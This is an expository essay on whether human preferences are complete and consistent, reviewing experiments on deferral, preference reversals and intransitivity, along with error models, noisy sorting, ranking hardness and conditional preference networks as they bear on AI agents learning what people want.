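Inertia can make a person miss a sure gain, as an example from the philosopher Adam Elga shows. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is anywhere between 30% and 70%. One bet wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't. Another wins her $15 if it stays dry and loses her $10 if it rains. Each bet has a negative average return at one end of her range, so she refuses both under inertia. Taking both would have earned her $5 for certain. If she knows that both bets are coming, she can avoid this by judging them as a package. So a person with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses, but she needs a sensible rule for choosing and has to plan ahead.

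### Looking for incomplete preferences in the laboratory

An experimenter cannot detect incomplete preferences by making people choose between two options, because someone with complete preferences could have made the same choice. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) explains this problem and proposes letting people postpone the choice.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested whether preferences are complete by offering participants choices between a sure payment and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants could commit to one option immediately or decide at a later session. Someone who was indifferent might also postpone, so the experimenters added a small bonus for committing immediately. Some participants still postponed, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. That conclusion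 assumes that people postpone because they cannot rank the options, but a person with a complete ordering might also want to wait if she expects her tastes to change.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) looked for a pattern of choices that most models of complete preferences rule out. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A's mix was known, and went from 100 red balls to none over 21 decisions, five balls at a time. For each decision, participants could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

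Someone who has picked red and thinks urn B is 40% red should be indifferent only when urn A holds exactly 40 red balls. But someone who can only say that urn B is between 30% and 60% red may be unable to choose in several decisions in a row. About half the participants chose the indifference option more than once. When urn B was replaced with a sure payment, hardly anyone chose it more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

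Some people may like to let chance decide. A person who dislikes unknown odds may also use a coin toss as a hedge, even if her preferences are complete. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to separate these explanations. About half of the participants who repeatedly left the choice to chance always refused to pay a small amount to do so, which fits Bewley's model. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests they wanted the coin toss for its own sake. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, also found choices that even flexible models of complete preferences could not explain. They attribute deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

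#### Paying to put off a choice

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real goods instead of gambles. They showed participants all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose a headset from every menu. The other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in another if that menu later counted. One in four participants won a headset, and anyone who had chosen one and then changed their mind lost £4 or £6.

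Of the 154 people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of the menus. People in the first experiment knew they could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. People in the second experiment could not try the headsets, but the proportion who deferred was not significantly different.

Some patterns of deferral showed which headsets people could not rank. One participant chose headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and chose z from a menu of z, w and y. She deferred when offered only v and z, and when offered all four. We would expect this if she preferred v and z to the others but could not rank them against each other. A model with incomplete preferences fitted better than a model with complete ones for 81% of the people who deferred, though it fitted only 30% of them perfectly. People also deferred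 about as often late in the experiment as early on. If they had a ranking but were unsure of it, we might expect them to defer less with practice.

#### Letting people answer "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people to make 50 comparisons between gambles on the word of the day. Participants could say that they ranked one gamble higher, that they ranked both exactly the same, or that they did not know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each participant's preferences from her answers, predicted which gamble she would choose in a new question, and gave some participants the predicted gamble. They left comparisons answered "I don't know" out of the estimate, so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess might make the estimate less accurate.

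Although 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, they gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. They seem to have understood how it differed from a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said "I don't know". They also tended to call gambles a tie when the payments were similar and to say "I don't know" when the payments were very different. This pattern is hard to explain by limited discernment, because people who struggle to tell options apart should have the most trouble with similar ones.

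Unclear odds explained little of the incompleteness. Of the participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% said "I don't know" at least once, against 43% of those who were unsure. In a version with known odds, 37% did. Most of the incompleteness therefore seems to come from imprecise tastes, such as not knowing how much risk to accept, so telling people more about the odds would not remove it.

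More people said "I don't know" when the gambles were harder to compare. In another version, Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some payments with unknown amounts and complicated formulas, and 76% of participants gave that answer at least once. About half gave it for each of the two most complicated pairs. But these participants lacked facts about the payments, so their answers are weaker evidence of incomplete tastes.

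Experiments can also let people express ties directly. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants can select several items from a menu. If that menu later determines their reward, they can take any item they selected and keep their full cash payment, but they lose money if they take any other item. This gives them a reason to select all the items they like best and no others.

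### What forced choice does to the data

People who have to choose between options they cannot rank may contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 57% of people who had to choose every time made consistent choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Part of this difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus leaves 57% for those who had to choose and 61% for those who could defer.

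The effect was clearer among indecisive people. Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave participants a personality questionnaire and compared the most and least indecisive thirds. Among the most indecisive participants, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. For the least indecisive, the figures were 70% and 72%. Participants who had to choose also became more consistent as they went on, so some may have been working out their preferences while answering.

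Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also answered the same questions without the options of a tie or "I don't know", with the free and forced versions in random order. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of the forced choices, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences in the free version. However, only 29% of the forced-choice violations involved a pair that the person called a tie or could not rank in the free version. Most involved only pairs on which the person stated a strict preference in that version.

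When participants stated a strict preference in the free version, they chose the other gamble in the forced version 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incompleteness that people don't know they have. On this view, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences, since that figure counts anyone with at least one reversal. But a person with complete preferences who had a 5% chance of a slip on each of 46 questions would have about a 90% chance of at least one reversal. Better evidence is that people reversed their choices most often on the pairs that other people said they could not rank, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 for the two sets of questions. However, people with complete preferences may also make more mistakes on difficult pairs.

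#### How a rational person can look irrational

Benavoli and colleagues show mathematically how forced choice can mislead an agent. They assume that a person with two utility functions resolves a conflict between them by taking a weighted average, and that the weights vary a little each time she has to choose.

Take the woman choosing between law and teaching, and let w be the weight she puts on the first utility function. Law scores 8w + 5(1 − w) and teaching scores 6w + 9(1 − w), so she picks law whenever w is above 2/3. Suppose that w averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the average weight, law scores 6.8 and teaching 7.2. Law is 2 points ahead on one function and 4 behind on the other, so Benavoli and colleagues' formula gives

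P(she picks law) ≈ Φ((6.8 − 7.2) / (0.1 × |2 − (−4)|)) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 0.25,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If someone asks her twice, she has about a 38% chance of giving different answers. But she will never choose shop work over law, because law is better on both functions.

An agent that assumes she has only one utility function will treat her changing answers as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues consider an agent that can make a decision itself, do nothing or let the person decide. Suppose the agent is certain that law is worth 6.8 to her and teaching 7.2. If it lets her decide, it expects her to pick law a quarter of the time, for an average of 7.1, which is less than the 7.2 it expects from choosing teaching itself. So it chooses teaching for her, even though neither job is a mistake by her own standards.

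If she can say that the jobs are incomparable, the agent can learn both utility functions. Provided she is rational, letting her decide is then never worse than the alternatives on every function. Reporting incomparability does not help if she really does make mistakes and the agent is certain that it knows her utilities. Benavoli and colleagues therefore also want agents to represent uncertainty about what people prefer.

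The experiments don't fully support their conclusion that current methods of aligning AI systems with human values are flawed from the start because the people who compare a model's answers usually have to pick one. Nielsen and Rigotti found so few incomparable pairs among simple gambles that they expect forced choice to reflect people's tastes fairly well there, but they expect it to cause more inconsistency when the options are complex.

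## What happens when people's answers contradict each other?

People also contradict themselves about options they can easily compare. An agent could deal with random slips by asking again, but some contradictions are too regular for that to work.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

To find out which of two bets someone prefers, an agent can ask her to choose one or to put a price on each. If she has a single ordering, both methods should give the same result. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like these:

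- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets pay just under $4 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet.

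Random slips should produce reversals in both directions, but when students had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, because students reported preferring their choice just as strongly when they later reversed it as when they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to account for the odds and the possible loss. If they lower it too little, they overprice a bet with a $16 prize. A choice between two bets gives them no such starting point, so the odds count for more. When another group named the highest price they would pay for each bet, their prices were lower, and those who chose the safer bet priced the other one higher only 51% of the time.

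In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with one student who had chosen a nearly certain bet over a long shot all three times, yet had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the bet he chose at 400 points each time.

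The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding, at least as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. They paid participants, let them say they were indifferent, and ran the sessions themselves. The reversals persisted, and paying participants seemed to make them more common.

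A reversal could mean that someone's preferences form a cycle, or that she prices bets differently from how she chooses between them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes how Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations. If someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6, the experimenter can offer her $5 in cash as an alternative to each bet. If she takes the cash instead of the long shot, $6 was too high a price. If she takes the safe bet instead of the cash, $4 was too low. Her choices form a cycle only if she prefers the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safe bet. Only 10% of the reversals were cycles, while nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

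Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which suggest a price less directly than a sum of money does. An agent that combines someone's prices with her choices should therefore expect contradictions that will not average out as it collects more answers.

### Preferences that go round in circles

Choices can also conflict with one another. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to bring this about:

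| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as slices of a disc, without numbers. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better odds. He tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles.

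One student picked gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time. Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that definition, six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

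Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that counting majorities can create a cycle that the person never had in mind. They imagine a professor who meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking of three places changes during the week:

- On Mondays it is alumni centre, library, café.
- On Wednesdays it is library, café, alumni centre.
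- On Fridays it is café, alumni centre, library.

Each ranking is transitive, but over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the café, and the café over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

Changing preferences can't explain every pattern, however. If someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, both must be true on at least 80% of occasions. If her preferences are transitive each time, she must also prefer A to C on at least 80%. In general,

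P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

One student in Tversky's experiment chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. If the student's preferences were transitive, they would have to choose a over e at least 30% of the time, but they did so in only 3 of 20 choices (15%). Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such limits together and found that this student's violations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight students violated the limits significantly.

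They found much the same in other data. Of 107 data sets that pooled answers from many people, four broke the limits significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not screened and added two sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of answers, two broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same student. The test was capable of finding violations, since it detected 77% of them in simulated data.

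Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice. The professor, for example, keeps the same ranking all day. Researchers have also disagreed about whether Tversky's result replicates. According to *Risky decision making*, later studies failed to replicate it, but Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many people's majority choices did form the predicted cycles.

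Response times may help settle the question. People tend to take longer and make more mistakes when two options are close in value to them. If mistakes caused the cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) looked at cycles in the majority choices from two earlier experiments. Every choice was fast in 54% of the cycles in one experiment and 90% in the other. This comparison does not rule out changing preferences, since someone whose preferences change, like the professor, could still choose quickly every day. But the researchers also devised a stricter test that allows for changing preferences, and concluded that a substantial share of the violations were real. People typically accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them when they saw the total.

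So some people do seem to have cyclic preferences over some gambles, but far fewer than a simple count of cycles suggests.

### The same moral dilemma, day after day

The gambles in these experiments were for small sums. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In one hard case, patient A would gain 25 years of life and has two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 20 years and has one. But B has waited seven years and could work 30 hours a week after the transplant, while A has waited five years and could work 10 hours.

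The participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, which analyzed answers from 52 people, six cases appeared twice per session. The researchers changed the positions of the patients and the order of the facts to make the repeats harder to notice.

People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time in three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in three hard ones. These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would still give their own most common answer about 59% of the time on average. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

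Haste does not seem to cause the contradictions. In the hard cases, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). They were least consistent when the two patients scored about equally under the priorities that Boerstler and colleagues had estimated for each participant.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73%. People therefore seem to differ from themselves across sessions almost as much as they differ from one another, although part of the disagreement comes from having so few answers per session. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models trained on different sessions agreed on only 89%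 of pairs.

The participants had nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might answer more consistently. But the link between instability and close calls is a problem for any agent that chooses its questions carefully, because it learns most about people's priorities from questions about close calls, which they answer least reliably. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore recommends considering how much people's answers are likely to vary before choosing questions this way.

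### Do people report preferences or construct them?

Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. He quotes an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire is the best guide to preferences. Another interpretation of these results is that people have stable preferences and make mistakes in reporting them.

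The kidney study fits fairly well with the idea that people have stable preferences but make errors when they answer, since errors should be more common when two options are close. Preference reversals are harder to explain this way because they mostly go in one direction. Even if people do have stable preferences, the answers alone do not show whether they really prefer the safe bet and are bad at setting prices, or whether their prices reveal their true preference and their choices distort it.

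In another of Slovic's experiments, people adjusted pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until they found both equally good. When they later had to choose between the two, they tended to pick the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important. If they were reporting a stable preference both times, we would expect the choices to split roughly evenly.

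Markets can make people more consistent. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether observed reversals in the first round of an auction, but the reversals eventually disappeared with repetition, feedback and penalties for inconsistency. It is unclear from this result whether participants learned to report what they had wanted all along or worked out what they wanted during the auction.

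Constructing a preference can be rational. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) note in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that participants in experiments often face unfamiliar options, and that the context of a choice may give them relevant information. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation, for example, has to construct a preference about it. But people don't have to construct every preference from scratch, since hardly anyone needs to deliberate about whether to win $16 or lose $2.

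If people have stable preferences but report them with random errors, an agent can learn those preferences more accurately by asking more questions. If the type of question shapes the preference, asking more questions of that type gives the agent a precise estimate that answers to another type of question would contradict. The agent can check for this by asking about the same options in two ways.

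### Turning scores into probabilities

To learn from inconsistent answers, an agent needs a model of how errors arise. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, s, and assumes that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If two options have the same score, the person chooses each half the time. As the difference in scores grows, she chooses the higher-scoring one more often.

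Boerstler and colleagues used a version in which a patient's score is a weighted sum of his or her attributes. Suppose someone's weights are 1.5 for each decade of life gained and 0.4 for each child. Patient A would gain two decades and has no children, so A's score is 3.0. Patient B would gain one decade and has one child, which gives 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. The difference is 1.1, so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75.

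She should therefore choose B about a quarter of the time. If B had two children, the difference would be 0.7 and she would choose B about a third of the time.

In practice, the agent searches for the scores that make the answers most likely. This is usually quick, because the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. Developers of language models fit the same formula to people's comparisons of AI outputs, which are often inconsistent too.

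The model fits the professor's choices badly because single scores cannot represent a cycle. It assigns all three meeting places the same score, so it predicts that she will pick each place in a pair 50% of the time, but in every pair she picks one place two thirds of the time.

The model also goes wrong when options are incomparable. Suppose the woman with the job offers picks law over teaching half the time, and picks the better-paid law job over the original law job 95% of the time. The model then gives law and teaching equal scores, so it predicts that she will also pick the better-paid law job over teaching 95% of the time. But if she cannot rank law and teaching, a small raise may hardly change how often she picks law over teaching.

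### What errors cost in questions

Suppose someone has a complete ordering, but each of her answers has a 25% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Sorting ten outcomes by binary insertion takes up to 25 questions. If it takes all 25, she will get them all right only about once in 1,300 attempts, and any wrong answer puts an outcome in the wrong place. A wrong answer to the first question about a new outcome sends it to the wrong half of the list. Wrong answers can similarly mislead an agent that is learning a compact model, such as a conditional preference network.

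The obvious remedy is to repeat each question and go with the majority. With nine repeats, the majority is wrong if at least five answers are wrong, which has a probability of

Σ C(9, k) × (1/4)ᵏ × (3/4)⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, or about 0.049.

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the nine answers are wrong. Asking each question nine times reduces the error rate from 25% to about 5%, but it raises the number of questions from 25 to 225. Even then, the chance of getting all 25 comparisons right is 29%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would have to ask each question 29 times, for a total of 725.

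The agent can ask fewer questions by stopping as soon as one option is three answers ahead. This takes an average of 5.6 answers per comparison and leaves an error rate of 3.6%, which is lower than the rate from asking each question nine times.

Computer scientists have found still better methods, which repeat doubtful comparisons more often and go back when later answers suggest a mistake. In 1994 Uriel Feige and colleagues proved that with independent errors, the number of questions needed to sort N outcomes still grows only in proportion to N log N, as it does without errors. In 2023 Yuzhou Gu and Yinzhan Xu worked out exactly how much errors multiply the number of questions for long lists. At a 25% error rate, sorting takes about 6.6 times as many questions as it would with perfect answers. If that factor applied to the list of 1,024 outcomes, the twelve hours of questions would become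 about eighty.

#### Why asking again may not help

These calculations assume that each time a person answers a question, her answer is independent of her earlier ones. But she may remember her last answer and repeat it to be consistent, misread the same word every time, or be in the same mood throughout the session. Suppose she answers wrongly every time for 15% of pairs, and occasional slips on the others bring her overall error rate to 25%. Repeating the questions can remove the slips, but it can't bring the error rate below 15%.

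Researchers try to make people's answers to repeated questions more independent. Tversky mixed in irrelevant gambles so that his students would not remember their choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues put several other questions between repeats of the same pair. Boerstler and colleagues spread the repeats over two weeks. These precautions require extra questions or a long wait, which someone trying to book a flight is unlikely to accept.

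Asking other people gives more independent answers, but those answers are about the other people's own preferences. Even a majority result may be uncertain. In one of the hard kidney cases, patient A received 52.9% of all the choices, although individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time.

In 2008, Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel studied the extreme case in which a person always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating it is useless. They assumed that errors on different pairs are independent. The agent then cannot expect to recover a long ordering exactly, because a wrong answer about two neighbours may leave too little other evidence to correct it. But with a number of questions proportional to N log N, it can very probably place each of the N outcomes within a distance proportional to log N of its true position. This works because an outcome's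 rough position depends on many comparisons, and independent errors tend to cancel out. Errors that all favour the same kind of option, such as long shots, would not cancel out.

### The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers

After an agent has asked all its questions, there may be no ordering that fits every answer. Suppose a traveller says she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Dublin, and Dublin to Cardiff. Every ranking of the three cities contradicts at least one of her answers. Three of the six possible rankings contradict exactly one, and her answers give the agent no reason to choose one of those three over the others.

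With more outcomes, an answer can be part of several cycles. Suppose she also prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Amsterdam to Cardiff, and Dublin to Amsterdam. Her preference for Cardiff over Bangkok is now part of a cycle with Dublin and another with Amsterdam. If the agent ignores that answer, both cycles disappear, and the ranking Bangkok, Dublin, Amsterdam, Cardiff satisfies her other five answers. If it ignores her preference for Bangkok over Dublin instead, the cycle with Amsterdam remains.

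A sensible aim is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. If the person has compared every pair, and each answer independently has the same chance of being wrong, which is less than one half, that ranking is also the one they are most likely to have. Choosing which answers to ignore is hard when many cycles overlap.

We can see why this is NP-hard by turning another hard problem into it. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every road has a camera on at least one end. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that finding the smallest number of cameras is NP-hard. We can translate the city's map into a set of comparisons:

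1. For each junction J, create two outcomes, J₁ and J₂, and record that J₁ beats J₂.
2. For each road between junctions J and K, record that J₂ beats K₁ and that K₂ beats J₁.

Every road now produces a cycle: J₁ beats J₂, J₂ beats K₁, K₁ beats K₂, and K₂ beats J₁. To break it, we must ignore one of these four answers. Ignoring "J₁ beats J₂" corresponds to putting a camera at J. It breaks the cycles for all the roads that meet at J, so it is always at least as useful as ignoring an answer that belongs to a single road. The smallest number of answers that a ranking must contradict therefore equals the smallest number of cameras needed, and a fast method for finding the best ranking would also solve the camera problem quickly.

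Many pairs in this construction have no recorded answer. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that the ranking problem is NP-hard even when the person has compared every pair, so asking the remaining questions would not make it easy.

For a short list of outcomes, a program can find the best ranking without checking every possible one. It builds the ranking from the top down and stores one result for each set of outcomes already placed. Ten outcomes make 1,024 such sets, but thirty make over a billion.

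For longer lists, the agent can settle for an approximation of the best ranking. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman analysed a simple method for when the person has compared every pair. The agent picks an outcome at random, puts everything she preferred to it above and everything else below, then repeats this within each group. On average, the resulting ranking contradicts at most three times as many answers as the best one does.

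That guarantee is useful if her answers are mostly consistent. If the best ranking of ten outcomes contradicts two of the 45 answers, this method contradicts at most six on average. But if the best ranking contradicts 15, the guarantee allows all 45 to be contradicted, which rules nothing out. The agent could guarantee at most 22 by taking any ranking and reversing it if it contradicts more than half the answers. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that a polynomial-time method can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum, such as 1%, but its running time rises steeply as that percentage shrinks.

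Finding the best ranking is also easier when errors are random than in the worst case. Under Braverman and Mossel's assumptions, the answers reflect the true ordering closely enough that their method very probably finds the best ranking in polynomial time. The running time still grows quickly as the error rate approaches one half, where the answers contain no information about the ordering.

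## How can preferences over millions of outcomes be written down briefly?

Even if an agent could resolve every contradiction in someone's answers, it would still need a way to write down the ordering. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, a ranked list of outcomes would have over a million entries. No notation is brief for every possible ordering, so each compact model assumes that the ordering has a particular kind of regularity.

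### "All else equal"

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes a remark the philosopher Hansson made to his wife when they were choosing a living-room table: "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that every round table is better than every square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference, Latin for "all else equal".

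A single statement of this kind covers many pairs. If tables had twenty yes-or-no attributes, Hansson's remark would rank 524,288 pairs, one for each combination of values for the other nineteen. Each pair is a *swap*, meaning its two outcomes differ in exactly one attribute.

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, combines many such statements, including conditional ones like preferring red wine to white if the main course is meat. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes, called its *parents*, that affect which value she prefers. A table then gives her preferred value for each combination of the parents' values, all else equal. We can draw a CP-net as a graph with arrows to each attribute from its parents. The CP-net is *acyclic* if no path of arrows leads from an attribute back to itself.

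### Dressing for the evening

Koriche and Zanuttini adapt an example from Boutilier and colleagues. Susan gets home late from work and has to change quickly for a ceremony, so her household robot chooses her clothes. An outcome has six attributes: coat (trench or parka), hat (large or small), jacket (black or white), trousers (black or white), shirt (red or white) and shoes (heels or flats). That makes 64 outcomes, but only the jacket, trousers and shirt matter to her. Her CP-net has six rules:

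- She prefers a black jacket to a white one.
- She prefers black trousers to white ones.
- If the jacket and trousers are both black, she prefers a red shirt. The same goes if they are both white.
- If the jacket is black and the trousers are white, she prefers a white shirt. The same goes if the colours are the other way round.

The graph has two arrows, from the jacket to the shirt and from the trousers to the shirt.

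Each rule ranks only swaps. To compare outcomes that differ in more than one attribute, the robot looks for a series of *improving flips*. An improving flip changes one attribute to the value that Susan prefers, given the rest of the outcome. Suppose she is wearing black trousers, and the robot wants to know whether she would prefer a black jacket with a white shirt to a white jacket with a red shirt. It starts from the white jacket and red shirt:

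1. The jacket and trousers have different colours, so a white shirt is better. The robot changes the shirt to white.
2. A black jacket is better than a white one. The robot changes the jacket to black.

By transitivity, Susan prefers the black jacket with the white shirt, as long as her coat, hat and shoes stay the same. The order of the flips matters because if the robot had changed the jacket first, it would have reached black clothes with a red shirt, and no improving flip leads from there to a white shirt.

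Boutilier and colleagues proved that this method finds every preference an acyclic CP-net implies. If no series of improving flips leads from one outcome to another, at least one complete ranking agrees with all the tables and does not put the second outcome above the first.

A CP-net is brief only if each attribute has few parents. With twenty yes-or-no attributes and at most two parents each, an acyclic CP-net needs at most 75 rules. But an attribute with 19 parents has a table of 524,288 rows. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) show that a CP-net can need a table this large even when the preference is simple. If someone wants one feature only when 19 other conditions all hold, twenty short statements can express this, but a CP-net needs the full table.

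### Outcomes that the rules leave unranked

Susan's rules rank a black jacket and black trousers first with a red shirt and second with a white shirt. A white jacket and white trousers come second to last with a red shirt and last with a white shirt. Of the four outfits in between, two have a black jacket and white trousers, and two have a white jacket and black trousers. The white shirt is better with both of these combinations, but no improving flips lead from one combination to the other. The rules therefore rank 24 of the 28 pairs of outfits, and six complete rankings agree with them.

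The rules rank only 192 of the 2,016 pairs that the 64 outcomes form, because they never compare outcomes with different coats, hats or shoes. If the robot knew that Susan was indifferent to these, it could treat outcomes with the same jacket, trousers and shirt as ties. It would then have 1,536 ranked pairs and 224 ties, with 256 pairs still undecided. But the lack of a rule about coats, hats or shoes doesn't by itself show that she is indifferent to them.

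A CP-net without any arrows leaves even more pairs unranked. If someone has a fixed preference on each of twenty yes-or-no attributes, the CP-net ranks one outcome above another only if it is at least as good on every attribute, which holds for about 0.6% of pairs. To rank the rest, the agent would have to know which attributes matter more, and CP-net rules cannot express this for independent attributes. Suppose Susan cared only about her jacket and trousers, preferred black for both, and cared more about the jacket. She would prefer a black jacket with white trousers to a white jacket with black trousers. The CP-net cannot rank these two outfits because each flip changes one garment, so a series of flips between them must pass through either the all-black outfit, which is the best, or the all-white one, which is the worst. Either way, one of the flips makes the outfit worse.

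### Consequences a person may not intend

When preferences for one attribute do depend on another, a CP-net can imply which attribute matters more, even if nobody was asked. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. She prefers fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup.

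These rules rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners, and they make the main course more important than the soup. Suppose two dinners have vegetable soup and the same wine, but one has meat and the other has fish. The dinner with meat ranks higher because the two differ only in the main course, even though vegetable soup is wrong for meat and right for fish. The rules leave only one pair unranked. One dinner in that pair has a single important fault (it has fish, but with the right soup and wine), and the other has two lesser faults (it has meat, but with the wrong soup and the wrong wine for that soup).

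Some ordinary statements of preference become contradictory if we take them to mean "all else equal". Someone might say that she doesn't mind whether her jacket is black or white but wants her trousers to match it. If the jacket's colour makes no difference, an all-black outfit is as good as a white jacket with black trousers, which is worse than an all-white outfit. The all-white outfit is as good as a black jacket with white trousers, which is worse than an all-black outfit. The all-black outfit would then be worse than itself. She presumably means that the two matching outfits are equally good, but they differ in two attributes, and a CP-net rule can only compare outcomes that differ in one.

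Two attributes can also depend on each other. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner whose choice of wine depends on the main course (red with meat, white with fish) and whose choice of main course depends on the wine (meat with red, fish with white). These preferences are consistent, but no acyclic CP-net can express them. Of the 24 strict orderings of the four possible dinners, 16 agree with some acyclic CP-net. The proportion falls quickly as the number of attributes grows.

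Preferences can contradict each other if the graph has cycles. Suppose a host wants the napkins to match the tablecloth but the tablecloth to contrast with the napkins. Whatever the colours, changing one of the two would be an improvement, and these improving flips eventually return to an earlier combination. Boutilier and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in an acyclic CP-net.

### Choosing is easier than comparing

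An agent can find the best outcome of an acyclic CP-net in time proportional to the number of attributes. It goes through the attributes, parents first, and gives each one its preferred value. Susan's robot picks a black jacket, then black trousers, then a red shirt. If the black jacket is in the wash, the robot starts with a white jacket, keeps the black trousers and switches to a white shirt.

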